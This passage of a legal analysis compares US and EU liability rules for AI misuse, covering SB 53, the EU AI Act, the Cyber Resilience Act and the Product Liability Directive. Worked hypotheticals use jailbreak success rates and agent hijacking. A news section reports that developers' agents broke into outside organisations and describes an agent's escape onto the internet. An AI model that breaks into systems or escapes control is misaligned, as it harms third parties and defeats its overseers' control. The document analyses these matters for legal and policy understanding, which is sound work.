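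These laws make it harder for the largest developers to avoid testing, but they do not cover most misuse. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A developer does not have to test for stalking, sexual images or self-harm, which account for most of the current lawsuits. Raising the input limit on an existing model might not count as a substantial modification. A $1 million fine would offset little of the $15.5 million that the developer in the table saves by not testing. The statutes also focus more on disclosure than on repair, so a developer that finds a serious weakness and ships anyway can comply if it reports its assessment honestly and its own framework allows the release.

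Because each developer writes its own framework, it can be penalised for breaking promises that a vaguer competitor never made. A developer that wants to minimise its exposure therefore has a reason to keep its framework vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It said it was confident that it had complied but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

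## What does EU safety regulation require before and after release?

The AI Act regulates by category, whereas American tort law applies much the same tests to every developer. Under the Act, a developer planning a new feature first has to work out what kind of system or model the feature belongs to, because two features with the same misuse success rate can carry very different duties.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is meant for a listed sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. This depends more on the company's intended purpose for the system than on what the system can do. An ordinary chatbot app is therefore usually not high-risk, even if people can get dangerous answers from it.

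A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and run inside many different products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, generally counts a model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations to train. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

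The categories often overlap. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-screening tool on top of Claude, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system, while Anthropic remains the provider of the underlying model. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's provider to document its tests and their results for the authorities, and to give businesses like the recruitment firm a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". A sharp rise in misuse at longer input lengths is arguably a limitation those businesses need to know about. Open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they have systemic risk.

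### Dates and fines

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The main changes delayed the high-risk rules and added two prohibitions (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The table also includes the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts.

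| Rules | Apply from | Maximum fine (share of worldwide yearly turnover) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
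| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | €15 million or 2.5% |

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million in fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models, far more than the maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Such a fine could easily exceed the cost of a filter.

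### A high-risk system

Suppose a firm sells a CV-screening tool and wants it to accept whole portfolios as well as short CVs. The firm's tests show that applicants who tamper with their documents can trick the tool into ranking them first 2% of the time with short CVs and 20% of the time with portfolios (invented figures). Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm would have to address that result under several articles.

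Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition has no exception for deliberate wrongdoing, so it can cover an applicant's cheating. The firm tested for this cheating, so it could hardly argue that it was unforeseeable.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The firm must estimate the risks of both proper use and foreseeable misuse. Article 9(2) ties the firm's protective measures to risks identified in the system's intended use, but Article 9(5) requires the firm to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of Article 9(2), as far as is technically feasible through design. The better reading is therefore that evaluating misuse and then doing nothing about it is not enough. The remaining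 risk must be "acceptable". Before release, the firm must also test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance, since the Act doesn't set them.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use or output by exploiting its weaknesses. An applicant who tampers with a CV and an outsider who hijacks someone else's agent both fit that phrase well. A paying customer who persuades a model to answer a forbidden question fits it less well, because the customer has permission to use the system.

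After release, Article 72 requires the firm to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the tool performs. American law rarely requires such constant monitoring. If the firm has reason to think the tool no longer complies with the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool immediately. American courts rarely impose such a duty without a government order. If the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

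Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A qualified applicant losing a job to a cheat probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, but the firm might have to report tampering that caused the tool to discriminate against women.

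The high-risk rules have been delayed to December 2027, and Orrick notes that systems in the listed uses that reach the market before then will face them only if somebody substantially modifies the systems afterwards. A substantial modification is, roughly, an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or intended purpose. If the firm launches its tool before December 2027 and adds portfolios in 2028, the new feature could bring the whole tool under the rules. The firm could avoid them for years by including portfolios at launch, even though it measured the same 20%. Systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any event.

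### The new ban on sexual images

The new prohibitions come closest to forbidding a developer from releasing a feature because of misuse. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick, they apply to apps designed for this purpose and also to any other system for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, unless that system's provider has put reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards in place.

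This standard resembles the American test of a reasonable alternative design, but a regulator can apply it before anyone is hurt. A developer's own test results would be strong evidence. If its testers obtained a prohibited image in 20% of attempts, the output was foreseeable and presumably reproducible, and the dispute would be about the safeguards. The outcome is less clear if a skilled tester succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A patient enough user could reproduce that result, but a safeguard that stops all the other attempts may well be effective enough.

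The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, too recently for these questions to have been decided. They would have been directly relevant to the Grok images of the previous winter. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms, so it would presumably handle a similar case on X.

### What systemic-risk models must undergo

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

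- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it cause harm
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A recital in the Act, reproduced in Springlex (2024), adds that the cybersecurity work should take account of "circumvention of safety measures". Recitals guide how the Act is interpreted but do not themselves impose duties.

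Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

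Every signatory to the Code must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for others, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from non-consensual intimate images. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much older and weaker models can make fake sexual images, so a developer could argue that its frontier model adds no systemic risk of that kind. Most of the harms in the current American lawsuits, including self-harm and stalking, could fall outside Article 55 for similar reasons.

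*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the Code, includes an appendix that sets out the tests required for the risks that do count. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must test it under the conditions in which customers will use it. A developer that tested only short inputs while preparing to sell a model that accepts long ones would not meet this requirement. Testers must also check whether safeguards hold up against determined attackers, and consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Outside evaluators must take part too, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

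These rules reduce the advantage a developer can gain under American law by not testing. The provider must give the AI Office all the results that matter for understanding a systemic risk, along with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. It must also record its key decisions about risk. In the earlier hypothetical, where a manager rejected a filter to avoid delaying a launch, the company would have had to explain that decision to the regulator if the risk was systemic.

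### When a new feature needs a fresh assessment

That company's tests found that raising the input limit would increase the misuse success rate from 2% to 20%. If the tests concerned biological weapons and the company had signed the Code, it would have given the AI Office a report before first releasing the model. The report would have explained why the risks were acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation invalid.

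The Code requires a new report and a full reassessment when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the original explanation. Examples include further training, access to additional tools and more computing power for each answer. The list doesn't mention longer inputs, but it is not exhaustive, and a tenfold rise in successful misuse would be hard to dismiss as immaterial. If a deliberate change triggers the reassessment, the provider must finish it before releasing the change, so the company could not have launched in May and promised to study the problem over the summer.

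If misuse grew without any change by the provider, perhaps because attackers had improved, the provider would have to update its report within a reasonable time. Providers must also send a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points set in advance, which may be based on time, user access or computing power. These tests are well suited to detecting a trend in misuse, but each provider chooses its own triggers, and one that chose only training milestones might miss growth caused by wider access.

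Providers must also monitor their models after release. The Code suggests collecting user reports, paying outsiders who find weaknesses, watching public forums, and gathering information about breaches of usage rules. Information about breaches is easy to gather for a hosted model but difficult for an open-weight one. Providers must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days.

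The deadlines for the first incident report largely match those for high-risk systems, with a separate five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. Providers must report even if their model contributed only indirectly. To encourage reporting, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A signatory may release a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable under criteria it sets itself. It must normally define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, explain which safeguards each tier requires, and justify why the result is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the danger or attackers defeat its safeguards. If the risk is too high, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards, and then assess the model again.

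The Code sets no fixed limit on misuse success rates. A developer might accept 20% for a model with too little knowledge to help an attacker, and reject 0.1% for one that could guide a beginner through making a weapon. Two developers with identical results can therefore reach opposite decisions and both comply, provided each can defend its criteria. A developer may even give its estimate only in words, such as "moderate".

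The Code also differs from the American risk-utility test in how it treats benefits. It encourages providers to preserve useful capabilities when they design safeguards, but its test for release does not provide for offsetting an unacceptable risk against the model's usefulness. It also does not require an inexpensive filter once the risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore satisfy the Code and still lose in an American court because it left out a filter that was worth its cost. The Code could also lead a developer to withhold a model whose benefits a jury would have found large enough to justify releasing it.

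### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), its main powers are to demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before ordering any measures, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

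The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the office. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "withdraw or even recall AI models".

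OpenAI and Anthropic were the first test of how far the Act reaches. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating both companies after their agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the AI Office was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. No fine or recall under these powers had been reported by early December.

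Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. But Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The testing exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent's escape onto the internet arguably counts as such a test, even if nobody intended one.

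The exemption might protect a developer from penalties for how it ran its misuse tests, but the developer cannot ignore what those tests found once it releases the feature in the EU.

A more practical limit is staffing. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. In 2025 the Code's chairs had called for 100 in its AI safety unit. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn that the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations, which the EU needs more capacity to verify. Their concern is well founded, because a regulator with so few testers will often have to rely on the results a developer chooses to emphasise.

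### Does the Cyber Resilience Act forbid selling a model with a known weakness?

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Its first annex requires manufacturers to sell them "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. On its face, the requirement could cover a measured misuse trend, since the developer knows of the weakness, has counted how often testers can exploit it and still sells the product.

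The law may cover a hosted model for customers who use it through an installed app but not for those who use it through a web browser. It covers remote data processing only if the manufacturer is responsible for the software that does the processing and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A chatbot app installed on a phone is a software product, and it is useless without the model on the developer's servers, so the law probably covers the model as part of the app. A customer who uses the same model through a web browser has installed no product from the developer. The recitals indicate that a standalone online service of that kind normally falls outside the law, though EU rules on the security of cloud services may apply.

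The second difficulty is whether a way round a model's safeguards counts as a "vulnerability". The law defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law's broad definition of a cyber threat mentions harm to users and "other persons". A plaintiff's lawyer or a strict regulator could argue that a way round the safeguards qualifies because it lets a user endanger others. For misuse of a model's answers, a narrower reading is much more convincing. The annex deals with unauthorised access and the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services, and software can give a user instructions for a weapon while keeping everyone's data safe and working without interruption. The broad reading could also make it unlawful to sell any leading model in a form the law covers, since the UK AI Security Institute has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

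If an outsider takes control of an installed coding agent and steals its user's files, the result is an ordinary security breach, even though the attacker exploited the model's behaviour rather than a programming error. The law should cover that weakness, but it is less clear what the developer must do about it. A programmer can often repair a conventional flaw completely, but the best available training and filters may only reduce an agent's chance of being hijacked from 0.4% to 0.1% per attempt. An absolute ban on such weaknesses would keep all these agents off the market. The requirement applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment", so a regulator has room to accept a small remaining risk that the developer has assessed and reduced. The regulator has much less room if the developer measured a 20% hijacking rate and left out a filter that worked.

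The ban on known vulnerabilities takes effect in December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reporting duty covers products already on sale, so a developer that discovers criminals hijacking its installed agents may have to report it now, even though this law does not yet forbid it to keep selling them.

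### What an injured person can get from these rules

Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach of the AI Act. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the Commission has opened an online complaint tool for cases within the AI Office's exclusive authority. A complaint may lead to an investigation but not to compensation. Neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act expressly gives people a right to damages when a company breaks it, as the EU's data protection law does.

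An injured person has to find a right to damages outside the AI Act. In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code allows damages for breach of a law intended to protect individuals, and courts will have to decide which duties in the AI Act qualify. Duties to protect applicants from a faulty screening tool seem more likely to qualify than duties to manage risks to society as a whole. A breach of safety rules can also help to prove that a product was defective under the Product Liability Directive.

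A victim may still struggle to prove her claim. The AI Office may hold a full account of a developer's tests and its reasons for going ahead with the release, but it must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Under the Code, providers have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A victim may therefore have to ask a court to order the developer to produce the test results she needs, even if she knows the regulator has them.

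## How does the EU's new product liability law treat a documented weakness?

The AI Act doesn't provide compensation, so most people injured by an AI feature in Europe will first seek it under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

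In the earlier discussion of test records, the hypothetical company's testers found that misuse succeeded 2% of the time at the old input limit, 20% at a longer limit, and 1% at the longer limit with a filter. Suppose the company launches a new model in the EU in January 2027 with the longer limit and no filter. A victim of misuse can win without showing what the testers knew, but the test results would still affect almost every step of her claim.

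### Products and defendants

The Directive defines software as a product. Its recitals specify that this includes software that customers access over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product would therefore be unlikely to succeed in Europe.

Information, however, is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bad health tip did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. It ruled against a woman who had followed the tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A developer could compare a chatbot's answer to that tip, although the recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot produces its answer by running. The comparison is stronger when a model accurately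 repeats a mistake from a web page than when it writes a dangerous answer of its own.

The victim can sue the company that developed the product and any company that put its own brand on it. If a business builds an app on another company's model, she can sue both companies for the full loss when a defect in the model made the app defective. The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the app's design or in the app maker's instructions. This defence might succeed if, for example, the app maker had left out the standing safety instructions that a bare model needs.

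Many leading developers are American. When a developer is based outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its representative in the EU, as well as the developer itself. The importer might be a European subsidiary that supplies the service. The representative must have the developer's written authorisation to carry out specified tasks. If the victim cannot identify any responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one, and the distributor is itself liable if it fails to do so within a month.

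The Directive also covers some cases that American product law misses because nobody sold the model. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and the Directive applies once the company first uses the product in the EU in the course of business. In Ramakrishnan's example of the unreleased model that feeds a man's delusions until he attacks his brother, the brother might therefore have a product claim in Europe. The claim would be harder to make if the company ran the model only on American servers, because it could argue that it had never put the model into service in the EU.

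The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside any commercial activity. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting users' personal data for most purposes. A company that gives away a model's parameters to attract customers to its cloud service would probably be acting commercially, although the Directive doesn't expressly address that case. Many open-weight models may not qualify as open-source anyway, because the recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code and being free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute. If a business builds a non-commercial open-source model into a paid app, the business, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the model.

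### Which losses count?

Only individuals can claim, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6. These are death and personal injury, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. In the table, each loss is assumed to be caused by a defect in an AI product.

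| What happened | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A user attacks a stranger with a model's help | Yes, her injuries |
| A fake sexual image leaves its subject with diagnosed depression | Yes, the depression |
| The same image humiliates her without making her ill | No |
| A hijacked agent deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes |
| A hijacked agent deletes a freelancer's client files | No |
| A thief uses a model to empty someone's bank account | No, the loss is purely financial |
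| A screening tool rejects an applicant because of her sex | No |
| An agent breaks into a company's servers | No, the company is not a person |

Under the Directive's recitals, financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability. The recitals don't mention injured dignity, but Article 6 doesn't include it in the damage that can be compensated. Most people in the fake images that Grok posted would therefore need a medical diagnosis of psychological harm before they could claim under the Directive. They might still have claims under data protection law or national rules on personality rights.

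If the damage qualifies, the victim recovers all resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. National law decides whether the victim also receives money for pain and suffering. The new law removes the old directive's €500 threshold for property damage, and member states may not cap the total that a manufacturer owes.

A developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability under the Directive, but it can still try to exclude liability for losses the Directive does not cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. The Directive would not help those customers recover lost money, but a person physically injured by a branded agent could sue the seller regardless of the contract.

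### How much safety is the public entitled to expect?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than EU or national law requires. The relevant expectation is that of the public at large, not of the developer or the victim. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test but is more favourable to injured people who neither bought nor used the product. In *Gaines-Tabb*, the court asked how safe a farmer would expect fertiliser to be. Under the Directive, people injured by a bomb made with the fertiliser could rely on what the public is entitled to expect.

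Article 7 requires a court to consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a product is defective. It lists nine, which include neither the product's usefulness nor the cost of making it safer. National courts may still consider both. Germany's highest civil court called for weighing risks against usefulness in a 2009 case about car airbags, under the old law. But a European claimant does not have to begin by proposing a reasonable alternative design.

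Reasonably foreseeable use is the most important of the nine circumstances for misuse. Under the Directive's recitals, it includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Another recital, on the burden of proof, limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer would argue that the phrase has the same meaning throughout the Directive, and that criminal use of its model is therefore not reasonably foreseeable use. The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse is not limited to lawful behaviour.

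That argument would not help against a distressed teenager who keeps talking to a chatbot until its safeguards weaken, because the teenager is behaving lawfully and predictably. Article 7 also requires courts to consider the needs of the intended users, so an app aimed at teenagers has to be safer for them than a tool for programmers has to be.

If an outsider hijacks someone's agent, that person also has a good claim, even though hijacking is a crime. Cybersecurity requirements are among the nine circumstances, and the recitals expressly cover products that are defective because a third party can exploit a weakness in them. A 20% success rate for hijacking would be strong evidence that an agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

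A stranger whom a criminal user attacks has the weakest claim, as she often does in America. The list of circumstances is not exhaustive, so she can argue that a company that measured the misuse had to allow for it. The developer can reply that a knife is not defective merely because someone stabs a person with it. Her claim would be stronger if a specific safety rule required a safeguard, because Article 7 treats a product that lacks legally required safety as defective, whatever the public expects. The AI Act's new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent may be such a rule. A woman shown in such images who has diagnosed depression could argue that an image generator without effective safeguards lacked the safety that the ban requires.

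Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. The parameters of most current models stay fixed between updates, but a chatbot may build up a memory of its user, and an agent may gain access to new tools. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour would be responsible for that behaviour. A developer therefore could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had instructed the model to behave as it did.

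The date at which a court judges the product may change the result more than any of these factors. Courts normally use the date the product reached the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, they use the date that control ended. The ability to supply software updates counts as control, and a hosted model stays under its developer's control for as long as it runs. In the earlier example of a filter that became worthwhile only when attempts at misuse grew fivefold, a European victim could argue that the model had become defective by the time it hurt her, whereas an American victim might have to rely on the developer's conduct after release.

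This is less clear for an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a safer version, which looks like an ability to supply updates, but can't install it on users' computers. The recitals exclude liability for missing security updates when supply or installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example when an owner doesn't install one. A developer that promptly published a fix could rely on this exclusion, but one that knew of a fix and didn't publish it would have a much weaker defence.

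### Does publishing a misuse rate change the expectation?

A developer that publishes its misuse rate can argue that it told the public what to expect. Under Article 7, the way a manufacturer presents a product is one of the circumstances to consider when deciding whether it is defective, and someone who has read that one in a thousand attacks on an agent succeeds cannot reasonably expect the agent to resist every attack.

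The argument has two weaknesses. First, under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Second, the public is entitled to a certain level of safety whether or not it has read a technical document about the product. Few people read system cards, and a stranger whom a user attacks has even less reason to read one. Publishing the 20% rate would therefore do little to reduce the hypothetical company's liability.

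Published rates are more likely to raise the expected level of safety, particularly competitors' rates. Gray Swan's attacks on agents, for example, succeeded far more often against most other companies' models than against Claude Fable 5.1. A person harmed through one of the weaker agents could use those figures to show that greater safety was possible. Article 7 limits this argument, because a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better one exists. She would also have to point to something else, such as the seriousness of the danger or the seller's claims about safety. The hypothetical company's old limit would help, because its customers had already used a version with a tenth of the misuse rate.

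Statistics can also establish a defect when nobody can reconstruct what went wrong in a particular case. In a 2015 judgment on implanted heart devices, the Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective because it belonged to a series with a potential defect, without proof that that particular device was faulty. The recitals to the new Directive contain the same idea. All users of a hosted model normally run the same software, so tests of the model could serve as evidence about the version that the victim or attacker used.

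### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could help a claimant who would otherwise receive thousands of raw test results.

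The victim has to make her claim plausible before the company has to disclose its records, and public findings help her do this. Anthropic's 2024 report that misuse grows with input length would make it plausible that another developer's longer limit had the same weakness. She could then ask for the March test results, the filter test and the manager's reply. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged, so a European court may see more of these communications than an American one.

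Article 9 applies to evidence held by the parties to the case, so it does not require the AI Office or an outside testing firm to hand over anything, although national procedure may. Under the recitals, companies should compile new documents from existing material where necessary, but member states differ on this. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft law expressly allowed courts to order this, while Finland planned to limit such orders to how a company presents existing evidence and to rule out fines for refusing. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) objected in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026) that the reform shifts the balance against industry and could encourage abusive claims, and it asked for stronger protection of trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets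 is reasonable for test records that describe working attacks, but a judge who can restrict access to documents can address most of it.

### Presumptions of defect and causation

If a company refuses to disclose evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. A chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself might be an equally obvious malfunction, but an agent that fails to resist one attack in a thousand is not.

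Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. For example, if a coding agent is defective because outsiders can easily make it delete files, a user whose private files disappear during an attack should benefit from this presumption.

Article 10 also has a broader rule for complicated cases. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, she need only show that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. Under the recitals, machine learning can be a source of such difficulty, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works.

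The rule could determine the outcome of cases where the missing safeguard would have worked most of the time. Suppose a safeguard would have reduced the success rate of misuse attempts from 20% to 5%. If the victim's attacker was typical and made only one attempt, there is a 75% chance that the safeguard would have stopped the attack. That would satisfy an American court that requires causation to be more likely than not. It might not satisfy a German court, where the judge must ordinarily be convinced of causation, but it should be enough under the rule to show that the missing safeguard was a likely cause. The company can still rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that this attacker made hundreds of attempts.

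None of these presumptions establishes which product caused the harm. A victim who doesn't know which of several models her attacker used has nobody to sue, even if she could easily prove the rest of her case.

### Could science have discovered the defect?

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 withdraws this defence for software that the manufacturer still controls, whether the defect comes from the software itself, an update, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that leaves a hosted model unpatched may therefore have to pay for the injuries that follow, even though the Directive does not itself oblige anyone to provide updates. American law, by contrast, rarely requires a seller to repair a product it has already sold.

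The development risk defence is potentially more useful to an AI company. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the old directive, the relevant time was when the product entered circulation. The new one extends it to the period in which the manufacturer keeps control. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), ties the defence to the moment when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. If researchers found a weakness while the developer was still running the model, the developer would then lose the defence for that weakness, even if nobody could have found it at launch.

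This defence is very unlikely to succeed when a misuse trend has been documented. The hypothetical company cannot prove that its weakness was undiscoverable, since its own testers discovered it in March. A competitor that never ran the test would also struggle, because the recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what the particular manufacturer knew. Anthropic's findings on input length, for example, were available to every developer once published. Results that a rival keeps secret may not count as accessible, since nobody outside that company can obtain them.

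The developer's best reply is to define the defect narrowly. It might concede that everyone knew longer inputs made misuse easier but argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular bypass the attacker used. That argument would be persuasive if the bypass was new and the model had resisted every other attack, but much less so if the victim's complaint is about the general level of protection. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has examined, so no developer can credibly claim that it could not have known its safeguards might fail.

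Not every country offers the defence. Freeman and colleagues list nine states that chose to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law already did, so a developer could be liable there even for a weakness that nobody could have discovered.

Because the legal test is objective, a developer gains less in Europe by not testing. The Directive provides only for compensation, so knowledge does not add punitive damages either. Without punitive damages, the developer in the earlier table of invented costs that tested and shipped without the filter would pay $60 million a year, half as much as before. Not testing would still be the cheapest choice unless the presumptions in Article 10 helped many more victims of the untested feature to win. But a developer would also save less by acting on a bad result, $14.5 million instead of $74.5 million.

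### When somebody else shares the blame

Under Article 13, a third party's act that contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The old directive had the same rule. In the earlier example, a jury assigns the criminal 90% of the blame for a $5 million loss, and the American developer could owe as little as $500,000. A European developer whose product was defective would owe the victim the full $5 million and would have to try to recover some of it from the criminal.

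Article 13 largely removes the superseding cause defence, but only after the victim has proved a defect and shown that it was one of the causes of the harm. A developer in a misuse case will therefore focus on Article 7, arguing that its model was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect and that the user alone was at fault. If a court accepts that deliberate crime is not a foreseeable use, and no safety rule required the missing safeguard, Article 13 will usually not help the victim.

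Under the new law, the injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate her damages. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT would fall under this rule if a similar case arose in Europe. A court could easily reduce the damages of an adult who spends hours defeating a safeguard and then hurts himself, but it should hesitate to reduce those of a child whose chatbot became less reliable as they talked.

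### Which products do the new rules cover?

As first published, the Directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive still covered those placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap by making the new Directive apply to products placed on the market after 8 December.

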